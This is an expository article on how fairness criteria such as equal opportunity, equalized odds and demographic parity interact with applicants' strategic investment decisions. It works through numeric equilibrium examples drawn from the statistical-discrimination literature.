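# Equal Opportunity, Equalized Odds and Acceptance Gaps When Applicants Respond to the Selection Rule

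## What do the fairness rules require, and how do applicants respond?

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are rules for checking whether a selection procedure treats groups of people fairly in the mistakes it makes. A lender, employer or university rarely knows for certain who will repay, do the job well or finish the degree. It relies on an imperfect score, so it rejects some good applicants and accepts some bad ones. Equal opportunity requires that good applicants have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds also requires that bad applicants have the same chance of acceptance in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed both rules for machine learning and took the pool of applicants as given.

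Economists of discrimination had long examined how selection rules affect the applicant pool, since people decide whether to study, train or save partly based on how they expect selectors to treat them. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, combined this work with research on fairness rules. In their model, equal opportunity can leave two groups with different levels of effort, but equalized odds prevents this if the firm applies it through a derived predictor. A derived predictor is a new decision rule that uses only the original score and group membership, with random choices if needed.

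Neither rule requires equal acceptance rates. A lender with perfect foresight that lends to everyone who will repay and to nobody else satisfies both rules, because it treats equally creditworthy people alike. But if 50% of one group and 30% of the other will repay, the lender accepts the two groups at those different rates. Hardt and colleagues consider permitting this ideal lender an advantage of their rules. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017) describes a similar but less comfortable result in a labour-market model, where the groups' outcomes stay unequal even though employers respond fairly to each worker's investment.

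### Error rates and three rules

Take two groups, A and B, and a firm that accepts or rejects each applicant. Four numbers describe how a group fares:

- The qualification rate, π, is the share of the group that is qualified.
- The true positive rate, TPR = Pr(accept | qualified), is the share of the group's qualified applicants whom the firm accepts.
- The false positive rate, FPR = Pr(accept | unqualified), is the share of its unqualified applicants whom the firm accepts.
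- The acceptance rate, Pr(accept), is the share of all its applicants whom the firm accepts, qualified or not.

Equal opportunity requires TPR(A) = TPR(B) but does not constrain the false positive rates. Equalized odds also requires FPR(A) = FPR(B), so every procedure that satisfies equalized odds satisfies equal opportunity, but the reverse does not hold. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates regardless of qualification. A firm could meet it by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Hardt and colleagues raise this as one of their objections to demographic parity.

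A single cutoff for everybody guarantees none of these three. Hardt and colleagues looked at 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting a person as in default if they failed to pay some debt for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. Under a single cutoff, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default, so the true positive rates differed between groups.

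An outsider can check demographic parity from acceptance counts alone. Checking the error-rate rules also requires a record of which applicants were qualified, which is harder to get because a lender does not see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### The order of moves

Most of this literature uses a game from Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), in which employers assign workers to better or worse jobs. Komiyama and Shimao keep its structure, replace the job test with the output of a trained classifier, and apply it to university admissions, hiring and credit.

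1. Each applicant learns a private cost, c, of becoming qualified. It may stand for money, time or plain drudgery, and it varies from person to person.
2. The applicant decides whether to invest. Those who pay the cost become qualified and the others do not, so π is now the share of the group that invests.
3. The applicant produces a noisy score. Higher scores are relatively more common among the qualified, but the two kinds of applicant overlap.
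4. The firm sees the score and the group, though not the investment, and accepts or rejects.
5. Both sides collect. Every applicant prefers acceptance, which is worth ω more than rejection; this difference is the applicant's stakes. The firm gains from each qualified person it accepts and loses on each unqualified one.

The firm wants only qualified people, has no preference for either group, and treats group membership as evidence of qualification. Suppose a score is twice as common among qualified applicants as among unqualified applicants. By Bayes' rule, an applicant with that score from a group that is 50% qualified has a two-in-three chance of being qualified. For an applicant with the same score from a group that is 30% qualified, the chance is about 46%. A firm that gains as much from a good acceptance as it loses from a bad one would accept the first applicant and reject the second.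 Without a fairness rule, the firm therefore sets a higher bar for the group it believes to be less qualified. A fairness rule restricts which pairs of bars, or more elaborate procedures, it may use.

### The investment condition

An applicant who invests gets in with probability TPR and has paid c. One who does not invest gets in with probability FPR and has paid nothing. Investing is worthwhile when

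ω × TPR − c ≥ ω × FPR,

which rearranges to

c ≤ ω × (TPR − FPR).

The right-hand side is the incentive to invest. If G(x) denotes the share of a group whose cost is at most x, the group's qualification rate is

π = G(ω × (TPR − FPR)).

Suppose acceptance is worth $10,000, the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.2. The incentive to invest is then (0.8 − 0.2) × $10,000 = $6,000. An applicant whose cost is $5,000 expects $8,000 − $5,000 = $3,000 from investing and $2,000 from not investing, and so invests. An applicant whose cost is $7,000 expects only $1,000 from investing, and so does not. If costs are spread evenly between zero and $12,000, half the group becomes qualified.

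The two acceptance rates affect the incentive to become qualified only through their difference. Rates of 0.7 and 0.1 give the same $6,000 incentive as rates of 0.8 and 0.2, although the firm accepts fewer people. A firm that accepts 98% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones offers an incentive of only $800, because nearly everyone gets in whether or not they are qualified. A firm that accepts almost nobody also offers little incentive. Coate and Loury show that the incentive rises from zero to a single peak and then falls back to zero as the firm raises its bar from the bottom of the scale to the top.

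*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same expression in a model of people who decide whether to commit a crime, knowing that a court will judge them on noisy evidence. The deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the extra chance of conviction that comes with guilt, which is again the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The court commits to a rule before anyone acts and wants as little crime as possible, so it makes this difference as large as it can in each group. If evidence relates to guilt in the same way in both groups, one threshold on the evidence achieves this for both, and their error rates are equal without any fairness rule. Coate and Loury's employers instead choose after workers have invested, so each employer can only estimate that investment and has no incentive to encourage more.

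Ordering firms to hold everyone to the same standard would work in Coate and Loury's setting, where the groups have the same costs and the score means the same thing in both. Zhu (2023), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, explains that in this model equal standards give equal incentives, so the groups become equally qualified and firms accept them at equal rates. Coate and Loury set the remedy aside because a regulator would have to see everything the employer saw about each worker. Their example is an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied one standard in two separate tenure decisions. Komiyama and Shimao add that, with a classifier in place of a test, a common cutoff can itself produce unequal incentives if scores run higher or are noisier in one group. These problems explain the interest in rules about rates.

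### From qualification to acceptance

A group's acceptance rate combines its two kinds of applicant. The firm accepts a share TPR of the qualified, who make up π of the group, and a share FPR of the rest:

acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR).

In the model, TPR − FPR thus appears in both applicants' incentive to invest and the effect of their investment on the acceptance rate.

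Now hold behaviour fixed and let a firm satisfy equalized odds, with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups. Group A is 50% qualified and group B 30%. Out of 100 applicants from each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Accepted in all | 50 | 38 |

The firm accepts 50% of group A and 38% of group B, although a qualified person has the same 80% chance of acceptance in either group. When both error rates are equal across groups, the gap in acceptance rates is always (TPR − FPR) times the gap in qualification rates, here (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 percentage points. A more accurate score widens the acceptance gap, up to the full 20 points for the lender with perfect foresight. A lottery would close the gap, but applicants would then have no reason to invest.

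Of the people the firm accepts, 80% are qualified in group A and about 63% in group B. This reflects a known conflict, which Jung and colleagues take as their starting point: under mild conditions, a procedure cannot equalize across groups both error rates and also the share of accepted people who are qualified. The conflict is usually stated with the groups' qualification rates fixed, but in this game those rates depend on how people respond. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that the classifier and the scores it uses determine the error rates, whatever share of the group is qualified. The error rates and the stakes then determine that share. The 12-point acceptance gap in the table therefore depends on the qualification rates of 50% and 30%, which may or may not stay unequal once people respond.

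### Equilibrium, effort and acceptance

In equilibrium, neither side gains by changing what it does. The firm uses the most profitable procedure that the fairness rule allows, given each group's qualification rate. Each group's qualification rate is in turn the one that the investment condition yields, given the error rates this procedure produces. The firm's beliefs about the groups are then correct, partly because it acts on them. One applicant is too small a part of the group to change those beliefs. In Coate and Loury's version, one employer also cannot change a group's qualification rate, because workers invest before they know which employer they will meet.

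Coate and Loury consider employers who start with a slightly wrong belief, set their bar by it, observe how many workers qualify, and revise the belief. An equilibrium is stable if this process corrects the error and unstable if the error grows. An equilibrium is asymmetric, whether or not it is stable, if the groups have different qualification rates. This can happen even when the groups have identical costs and scores, because the two conditions may have several solutions and each group may settle at a different one.

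Two groups can differ in how many of their members invest (the effort gap, π(A) − π(B)) or in how many the firm accepts (the acceptance gap). Shimao, Khern-Am-Nuai and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic best-response fairness framework for fair machine learning*, object that nearly all fairness algorithms address disparity in predictions and ignore disparity in behaviour, which may persist and enter the data for the next round of training. Komiyama and Shimao measure disparity by the effort gap alone. Under equalized odds, the choice of measure makes little difference because the acceptance gap is a fixed multiple of the effort gap.

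Equal effort and equal acceptance rates do not always occur together. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the firm accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in group A, but 70% and 10% in group B. Both groups have the same incentive to qualify and make the same effort, yet the firm accepts 50% of A and 40% of B. Coate and Loury worried about the opposite case. Suppose group A is as before, but only 30% of group B is qualified and the firm sets a lower bar for B, accepting 85% of its qualified and 35% of its unqualified applicants. The firm now accepts half of each group, as demographic parity requires, but the lower bar has cut group B's incentive to qualify from $6,000 to $5,000. If 30% of people in each group can qualify for less than $5,000 and 50% can for less than $6,000, applicants in both groups are already making their best choice, so they have no reason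 to close the 20-point gap in qualification.

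## Why can similar groups end up with different effort and acceptance rates?

Economists have two main explanations for gaps between groups when the selector is not prejudiced. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the first to Edmund Phelps, who assumed that groups differ from the start, either in average skill or in how precisely a test measures it. They trace the second to Kenneth Arrow, who let people choose whether to acquire a skill. Identical groups can then end up with different skill levels because employers expect different things of them, and those expectations affect how many people in each group acquire the skill. Coate and Loury's game formalises Arrow's idea.

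### How beliefs confirm themselves

The firm gains x_q from each qualified person it accepts and loses x_u on each unqualified one. It therefore accepts an applicant whose chance p of being qualified satisfies p × x_q ≥ (1 − p) × x_u. Let l be the likelihood ratio of a score: how many times more common the score is among qualified applicants than among unqualified ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds p/(1 − p) equal l × π/(1 − π), so the firm accepts when

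l ≥ (x_u / x_q) × (1 − π)/π.

If the gain and the loss are equal, an applicant from a group that is 50% qualified needs a score with a likelihood ratio of at least 1. The required ratio rises to about 2.3 if 30% of the group is qualified, and to 5 if one sixth is. Higher scores have higher ratios, so the cutoff falls as the firm expects more of the group to be qualified. If no score reaches the required ratio, the firm rejects the whole group.

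Applicants have the strongest incentive to invest when the cutoff is at the score where the likelihood ratio l equals 1. Raising the cutoff slightly rejects people who score just above the old one. Where l is below 1, such scores are more common among the unqualified, so the false positive rate falls faster than the true positive rate and the incentive grows. Where l is above 1, the true positive rate falls faster and the incentive shrinks. With equal gains and losses, the firm sets the cutoff at l = 1 only for a group that it believes is half qualified. If it believes that less than half of a group is qualified, it sets a higher cutoff. The more pessimistic it is, the higher the cutoff and the weaker the incentive, so fewer people invest, as the firm expected.

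One graph can show both responses, with the cutoff on the horizontal axis and the qualification rate on the vertical axis. The firm's curve gives the qualification rate that would lead it to choose each cutoff, and it slopes down. The applicants' curve gives the share who invest at each cutoff. If nobody would qualify without a reward, this curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and returns to zero, so it lies below the firm's curve at both ends. If it rises above the firm's curve anywhere in between, the two must cross at least twice. Each crossing is an equilibrium, and identical groups can settle at different ones.

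Fang and Moro show that, for any given test and payoffs, some spreads of costs produce several crossings and others do not.

When there are several crossings, the firm and the applicants both do better at the one with more investment. No applicant can move the group there alone. One person's investment slightly improves the firm's estimate of everyone in the group, but the investor gets almost none of the benefit. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, therefore describes Arrow's kind of discrimination as an inefficient coordination failure.

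In this model, the favoured group loses nothing if the other group catches up. Fang and Moro remark that the two could live on separate islands. This result depends on wages being fixed and on each worker's output not depending on anyone else's. In Moro and Norman's model, which the survey also covers, firms compete on wages and need both skilled and unskilled labour. When one group invests more, skilled labour becomes less scarce, which weakens the other group's incentive to invest. The groups may then specialise in different jobs, and the favoured group has something to lose from equality.

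### Two identical groups in a three-score game

Zhu (2023), in *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination*, builds a game small enough that readers can check every number. The firm gains 1 from accepting a qualified applicant and loses 1 from accepting an unqualified one, and acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant. One sixth of each group would invest in becoming qualified without any reward, because their cost of doing so is zero or negative. Another sixth have costs above 2/3. The rest have costs spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, so an incentive of c leads a share 1/6 + c of the group to invest, for c up to 2/3.

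The test has three results, L, H− and H+. A qualified applicant gets each with probability 1/3. An unqualified applicant gets L with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. This is the limit case of the game, in which H− and H+ are equally good evidence. Take 180 applicants from each group, and suppose that half of group A but only one sixth of group B is qualified:

| Score | A, qualified | A, unqualified | B, qualified | B, unqualified |
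|---|---|---|---|---|
| H+ | 30 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| H− | 30 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| L | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 90 | 90 | 30 | 150 |

In group A, two thirds of the applicants with either high score are qualified, so the firm accepts them. Only a third of those with L are qualified, so it rejects them. As a result, it accepts 90 of the group's 180 applicants. In group B, 2/7 of applicants with a high score and 1/11 of those with L are qualified. Both shares are below one half, so the firm rejects the entire group.

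The applicants are also making their best choices. In group A, the true positive rate is 2/3 and the false positive rate is 1/3, so the incentive to invest is the difference, 1/3. This leads 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 of the group to invest. In group B, both rates are zero, so only the sixth who need no reward become qualified. A member of B with a cost of 0.05 would lose 0.05 by investing, since the firm would reject her anyway. If the firm accepted group B's high scorers, it would gain 20 and lose 50.

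The game has another equilibrium, at a qualification rate of one third. High scorers are then as likely to be qualified as not, and the firm, which is indifferent between accepting and rejecting them, accepts half. The incentive to invest is 1/6, and one third of the group invests. This equilibrium is unstable. If the firm believes that 40% of a group is qualified, it accepts all the high scorers and half the group invests. If it believes that 30% is qualified, it rejects them all and investment falls to one sixth. Two groups with the same costs and the same test can therefore diverge permanently because the firm's first guesses about them were on opposite sides of one third. When H+ is slightly better evidence than H−, Zhu finds five crossings instead of three.

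Equal opportunity would forbid the firm's treatment of A and B, since their true positive rates are 2/3 and zero. Zhu proves that the rule removes every such gap in this model. Two better-known remedies do not remove all of them.

### Equal acceptance rates

Demographic parity prevents a firm from shutting a group out, but the firm chooses how to comply. Coate and Loury show that it may comply by accepting people it believes to be unqualified, which they call patronizing the group. Fang and Moro work through the algebra of Coate and Loury's example, in which a test has three possible results. Only qualified people can pass, only unqualified people can fail, and both can get an unclear result.

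Suppose that 70% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones get an unclear result. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and acceptance is worth 1. The firm gains 1 from a qualified applicant and loses 2 on an unqualified one. Without a fairness rule, the following is an equilibrium:

- In group A, 80% are qualified. Of every 100 applicants, 56 qualified and 4 unqualified people get unclear results. The firm gains 56 and loses 8 by accepting them, so it accepts everybody who does not fail. The true positive rate is 1, the false positive rate is 0.2, and the incentive of 0.8 keeps 80% investing.
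- In group B, 30% are qualified. The unclear results come from 21 qualified and 14 unqualified people, so accepting them would gain 21 and lose 28. The firm accepts only those who pass. The true positive rate is 0.3, the false positive rate is zero, and 30% invest.

The firm accepts 84% of group A and 9% of group B. A regulator then requires equal acceptance rates. The firm can reject some of A's unclear cases, who are worth 0.8 each on average, or accept people from B who failed, at a loss of 2 each. Group A makes up four fifths of applicants, so lowering its acceptance rate by one percentage point means rejecting four people for every one the firm would add to raise B's rate by one point. The firm loses 3.2 by rejecting four people from A and only 2 by accepting one from B, so it keeps A's rate at 84% and raises B's to match by accepting people who failed.

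Members of B now have a good chance of acceptance without qualifying, so fewer of them invest. If the firm keeps revising its beliefs, B's qualification rate falls from 30% to about 23%, then 21%, and settles at 20%. At that point the firm accepts all the qualified members of B and 80% of the unqualified ones. The incentive is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which makes the 20% rate self-sustaining. The firm accepts 84% of each group, while the qualification gap has grown from 50 to 60 points.

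Parity also allows an equal outcome in which 80% of both groups are qualified, but that outcome is unstable in this example. If the firm comes to believe that 79% of B is qualified, it accepts a few members of B who fail to fill the quota, and B's qualification rate drops to 76% and keeps falling. Parity can raise effort in other cases. Under the patronizing policy, B's qualification rate settles at one minus A's, which is 20% here, so B would have gained if it had started below 20%. But the groups' qualification rates still differ, and their acceptance rates stay equal only while the rule is in force. If the regulator lifts it, the firm again accepts only the members of B who pass, and B returns to a qualification rate of 30% and an acceptance rate of 9%.

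Zhu explains the problem as an overshoot. As the firm becomes more lenient toward the disadvantaged group, that group's incentive first rises until it equals the other group's. But if the firm still believes the group is less qualified, equal treatment gives it a lower acceptance rate, so parity requires more leniency than equal incentives do. In the example, treating B like A would have given both groups an incentive of 0.8, but with 30% of B qualified, the firm would have accepted only 44% of the group, short of the required 84%.

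Coate and Loury also identify conditions under which parity must work. Each cutoff produces some acceptance rate for the group once applicants have responded to it. If that rate falls steadily as the cutoff rises, only one cutoff produces any given rate, so equal acceptance rates imply equal standards. Patronizing requires the rate to rise over some range, which happens when a stricter cutoff leads enough additional people to qualify to outweigh the extra rejections. Komiyama and Shimao add that patronizing is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small and the classifier is accurate, since the firm then loses little by accepting a few unqualified people and much more by turning away many qualified ones.

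It is uncertain how often this would happen in practice. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the theory in a laboratory and easily reproduced most features of the benign equilibrium, in which parity ends the stereotype, but behaviour diverged from the prediction in the patronizing case. Assuming a fixed reward also makes the policy look better in one respect, because members of B can then only benefit from easier acceptance. Fang and Moro report that when firms compete on wages, parity can reduce the pay of the group it is supposed to help.

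### One cutoff for everyone

Komiyama and Shimao give two examples of a single cutoff that produces unequal incentives.

In their example of shifted scores, unqualified members of group A average 0 and qualified members average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scores follow the same pattern but run 10 points higher. Group B is a tiny share of the applicants, so the firm fits its cutoff to group A and sets it near 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the firm accepts 69% of A's qualified applicants and 31% of the unqualified ones. With the $10,000 stakes used earlier, A's incentive to invest is about $3,800. The firm accepts almost everyone in B at the same cutoff, qualified or not, so B's incentive is close to zero and hardly anyone in B invests. If B's scores ran 10 points lower instead, the incentive would also be close to zero, but the firm would accept almost nobody in B.

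The other example concerns accuracy. Qualified and unqualified applicants again average one point apart in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 10 in group B. With a cutoff midway between the two averages, the incentive in A is still about $3,800. In B, the score barely separates qualified from unqualified applicants, so the firm accepts 52% of the qualified and 48% of the unqualified, and the incentive is about $400. No other cutoff for B, including a more lenient one, would raise the incentive, because it peaks at the midpoint.

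A single cutoff can still lead to unequal outcomes when the test treats both groups alike. Zhu adds a marker to the three-score game, which could be a postcode and takes the value W or B. The marker indicates group membership but is unrelated to qualification within a group. The firm cannot use group membership, but it can use the marker to estimate each applicant's chance of being qualified. If the marker is perfect, high scorers marked W have a 2/3 chance and high scorers marked B have a 2/7 chance. A cutoff of one half on this raw estimate accepts every high scorer marked W and nobody marked B, which exactly restores the unequal equilibrium.

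Effort and acceptance rates still differ if the marker is wrong for one applicant in twenty. Group A's incentive is then 0.95 × 1/3, and about 48% of its members invest. Group B's incentive is 0.05 × 1/3, and about 18% invest. Among high scorers, about 64% of those marked W and 33% of those marked B are qualified, so the firm still accepts only high scorers marked W. It accepts 47% of group A and 2% of group B. According to Zhu's Proposition 1, banning the use of group membership does not reliably end discrimination.

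Removing group membership from the regulator's data makes the inequality harder to correct. Zhu shows that the same records could have come from a different market, in which the marker does measure qualification and both groups face the same incentive. Without group membership, the regulator cannot tell the two markets apart, so no rule based on those records alone can correct the unequal market and leave the equal one unchanged.

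### A common classifier when groups differ

In most of these examples, the firm uses a one-dimensional test. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) allows any number of features and any kind of classifier, and lets the features of qualified people differ between groups. The institution repeatedly retrains a single classifier for all groups to maximise its profit, and each new cohort decides whether to invest based on the current classifier.

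Their simplest case uses a score between 0 and 1. In group A, everyone who invests scores above 0.4 and everyone else scores below it. In group B the dividing line is 0.8. Scores are spread evenly on each side of the line. The firm could thus judge each group perfectly on its own, but no single cutoff suits both. Acceptance is worth 0.6, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so perfect judgement would lead 60% of a group to invest. The total weight of a qualified member of A in the firm's profit equals that of an unqualified member of B. Three cutoffs then produce an equilibrium:

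| Cutoff | A qualified | B qualified | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| 0.57 | 43% | 43% | 31% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% | 7% | 60% |

At a cutoff of 0.4, the firm judges every applicant from A correctly but accepts half of B's unqualified applicants, which halves B's incentive. Raising the cutoff by 0.1 would reject 10 more of every 100 members of A, all qualified, but only about 9 more of every 100 members of B, all unqualified, so the firm stays at 0.4. At a cutoff of 0.8, the firm judges every applicant from B correctly but accepts only a third of A's qualified applicants. Lowering the cutoff by 0.1 would add about 3 qualified people from A and 5 unqualified people from B, so the firm stays at 0.8.

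The middle cutoff, 0.57, equalises effort but is unstable. A small rise in group A's qualification rate makes a lower cutoff more profitable, which encourages effort in A, discourages it in group B and moves the cutoff down to 0.4. A small rise in B's rate moves it up to 0.8. Again, a smaller gap in effort does not mean a smaller gap in acceptance. At 0.4, B is half as qualified as A but has a slightly higher acceptance rate, while at 0.57 the groups make equal effort but their acceptance rates differ by 28 percentage points.

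Both unequal equilibria exist only when acceptance is worth between about 0.55 and 0.69. Below that range the firm always ends at 0.8, and above it at 0.4. Liu and colleagues find a similar pattern with many features, even when the groups are mirror images and neither has an inherent advantage. If the institution gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses from accepting an unqualified one, the classifier settles on the rule that suits whichever group began with more qualified members. If the loss is greater, the classifier never settles, because the institution switches to the rule that suits the less qualified group, that group invests more, and the institution switches back.

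Using a separate classifier for each group solves this problem when the firm can judge each group perfectly. Both groups in the example would reach 60%, and in general no group does worse than under a common rule. But in most real cases, the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants overlap, and separate classifiers then bring back Coate and Loury's trap. A firm that judges a poorly qualified group separately may set a stricter standard than it would for a mixed pool, which keeps the group poorly qualified.

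Liu and colleagues illustrate this with simulations based on the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. When investment costs were spread evenly, separate classifiers raised the qualification rates of white and Asian applicants and lowered those of black and Hispanic applicants, all by less than three percentage points. When costs were bunched around two values, the effects were much larger and depended on where each group started. Only the score distributions come from real data; the investment behaviour comes from the model.

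Subsidies that lower the cost of becoming qualified worked better. Liu and colleagues prove that, even when scores overlap, lowering a group's qualification costs under its own classifier creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate than before, though the proof doesn't guarantee that the group will reach it. In the simulations, subsidising black applicants generally raised their qualification rate under both common and separate classifiers, but large subsidies sometimes reduced investment in other groups. When the subsidy brought the average cost below 0.35, compared with 0.6 for everyone else, the subsidised group's rate began to fall. With separate classifiers and an average cost of 0.30, its rate kept cycling between higher and lower values. Coate and Loury similarly expected direct payments to workers who advance to break down stereotypes more reliably than quotas on employers.

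## Why can equal opportunity leave a gap?

Komiyama and Shimao prove that equalized odds leaves no gap in effort, then state in one sentence, without an example, that equal opportunity can leave one. A gap can remain because, under the investment condition, applicants compare their chance of acceptance if they invest with their chance if they do not, and equal opportunity equalizes only the first of these across groups. A firm can therefore comply while accepting unqualified applicants far more often in one group than in the other.

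Suppose both groups have the same stakes, ω, and the same true positive rate, t. The incentive to invest is ω × (t − FPR(A)) in group A and ω × (t − FPR(B)) in group B, so

A's incentive − B's incentive = ω × (FPR(B) − FPR(A)).

Equal opportunity equalizes true positive rates, so any difference in incentives between the groups comes from their false positive rates. With stakes of $10,000, a false positive rate 20 percentage points higher in group B lowers B's incentive by $2,000 relative to A's. The incentive formula applies even if the score is more accurate for one group, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* uses it in a model where both accuracy and costs differ by group. Liu and colleagues point out that a high false positive rate in hiring encourages underqualified applicants.

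Hardt and colleagues use a graph that illustrates this. Each cutoff on a score gives a group a false positive rate, plotted on the horizontal axis, and a true positive rate, plotted on the vertical axis. These points form the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Equal opportunity gives both groups the same true positive rate, so their points are at the same height, but their false positive rates may differ. The group with the higher false positive rate is further to the right and has the weaker incentive.

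If the score relates to qualification in the same way in both groups, their ROC curves coincide, and equal true positive rates normally mean equal false positive rates. Zhu's proof that equal opportunity closes the gap applies to a market of this kind. A gap can remain when the score is more accurate for one group.

### A test that is less accurate in one group

A pass/fail test gives a simple example. In both groups, 80% of qualified people pass. Among unqualified people, 20% pass in group A and 40% in group B. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.7 in both groups. The firm gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 1.2 on each unqualified one.

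Suppose the firm accepts exactly those who pass. The incentive in group A is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so everyone with a cost below 0.6 invests, which is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.5 = 80% of the group. In group B the incentive is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and (0.4 − 0.2)/0.5 = 40% invest. An applicant with a cost of 0.5 expects 0.3 from investing, whichever group she is in. She invests if she is in group A, where she expects 0.2 from not investing, but not if she is in group B, where she expects 0.4.

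The firm sees only the test result and the group, so it has four kinds of applicant to decide about. Out of 100 applicants from each group:

| | Qualified | Unqualified | Firm's profit if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pass | 64 | 4 | 64 − 4.8 = 59.2 |
| A, fail | 16 | 16 | 16 − 19.2 = −3.2 |
| B, pass | 32 | 24 | 32 − 28.8 = 3.2 |
| B, fail | 8 | 36 | 8 − 43.2 = −35.2 |

In both groups, the firm profits from accepting applicants who pass and would lose money by accepting those who fail. Accepting a random share of either set would only scale down that profit or loss, so the firm has no reason to do anything other than accept everyone who passes and no one who fails. It accepts 68% of group A and 56% of group B.

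This rule also satisfies equal opportunity, because the firm accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. The firm would choose it without regulation, so imposing equal opportunity changes nothing. This result depends on how much the firm loses when it accepts an unqualified person. If it lost less than 1, it would also accept the members of A who fail. If it lost more than about 1.33, it would reject the members of B who pass unless a fairness rule stopped it.

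The equilibrium is stable. The firm keeps the same rule as long as it believes that between 23% and 83% of group A and between 37.5% and 78% of group B are qualified. If it starts by believing that half of each group is qualified, it accepts those who pass, and effort moves to 80% in A and 40% in B. Unlike the identical groups in Coate and Loury's game, these groups diverge even when the firm starts with the same belief about both.

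More favourable beliefs would not help group B either. If the firm accepts a fraction *a* of those who pass the test and a fraction *b* of those who fail, B's incentive is 0.4 × (*a* − *b*), which is at most 0.4. B's effort therefore cannot exceed 40% with this test.

Equal opportunity still does some good in this market. Without a fairness rule, the market has a worse equilibrium in which the firm believes that nobody in B is qualified and rejects the whole group. Nobody in B then invests, since even the cheapest investment costs 0.2. Under equal opportunity, a firm that rejects all of B's qualified applicants must also reject all of A's. If the groups are equally large, it would lose 59.2 per 100 members of A. If it instead accepts the members of B who pass, it loses at most 40 × 1.2 = 48 per 100 members of B, even if they are all unqualified. The firm therefore accepts them, which gives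 B an incentive of 0.4 and raises its effort from zero to 40%. The rule halves the effort gap from 80 points to 40 and has no further effect.

### Equal acceptance with unequal effort

Group B has both less effort and a lower acceptance rate in this example. That is not inevitable, because a higher false positive rate affects acceptance in two ways. It discourages investment, which leaves fewer qualified people to accept, and it lets in more of those who did not invest. When the true positive rate is t in both groups,

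acceptance gap = (π(A) − π(B)) × (t − FPR(A)) − (FPR(B) − FPR(A)) × (1 − π(B)).

The first product is B's loss from lower effort, and the second is its gain from easier acceptance of its unqualified members. In the example, the products are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves a gap of 12 percentage points.

Now let costs run evenly from 0 to 1, and let the firm lose 0.6 on each unqualified person. Everything else stays the same. The incentives are still 0.6 and 0.4, so 60% of A and 40% of B invest. The two products are both 0.12, and the acceptance gap vanishes. If the test becomes still less accurate for B, so that half of its unqualified members pass, the acceptance gap reverses:

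| | B's false positive rate | A's effort | B's effort | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.2 to 0.7, loss 1.2 | 40% | 80% | 40% | 68% | 56% |
| Costs 0 to 1, loss 0.6 | 40% | 60% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| Costs 0 to 1, loss 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 56% | 59% |

Accepting only those who pass remains the firm's best rule in both new cases. Of 100 members of group A, 48 qualified and 8 unqualified people pass, so accepting them earns 43.2. Accepting those who fail would lose 7.2. In group B, when the false positive rate is 40%, accepting those who pass earns 32 − 14.4 = 17.6, and accepting those who fail would lose 13.6. When the rate is 50%, 24 qualified and 35 unqualified people pass, so accepting them earns 24 − 21 = 3, and accepting those who fail would lose 15.

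In the middle row, the firm satisfies both equal opportunity and demographic parity without being required to. A regulator who checked both rules would find no violation, although members of group A are one and a half times as likely as members of group B to become qualified. In the last row, 86% of the people the firm accepts from group A are qualified, compared with only 41% of those it accepts from group B. A regulator who looked only at acceptance rates would not see this difference and might conclude that the firm favours B.

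With costs from 0 to 1, a group whose false positive rate is f has an acceptance rate of 0.64 − 0.6f + f². The acceptance rate falls until f reaches 0.3 and then rises, so false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4 give the same acceptance rate. We can therefore infer little from an acceptance rate about how accurate the test is or how much effort it encourages.

Within the model, members of B do at least as well as members of A with the same cost of investing. Those who invest have an 80% chance of acceptance in both groups, and those who do not invest have a better chance in B. The firm bears the loss, earning 3.2 per 100 applicants from B in the original example, compared with 59.2 from A. The effort gap harms B's members only if qualifications have value beyond this decision, such as higher pay elsewhere or a better reputation for the group. That is plausible for schooling and job skills, but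 the model does not include it.

Hardt and colleagues saw this division of losses as a strength of equal opportunity. They acknowledged that the rule makes it easier for members of a minority group who will default to get loans. They argued that "the incentives are aligned properly" for the lender, because it pays for its own poor predictions and can invest in better ones. Until the lender improves its score, though, the same false positives weaken the applicants' incentives.

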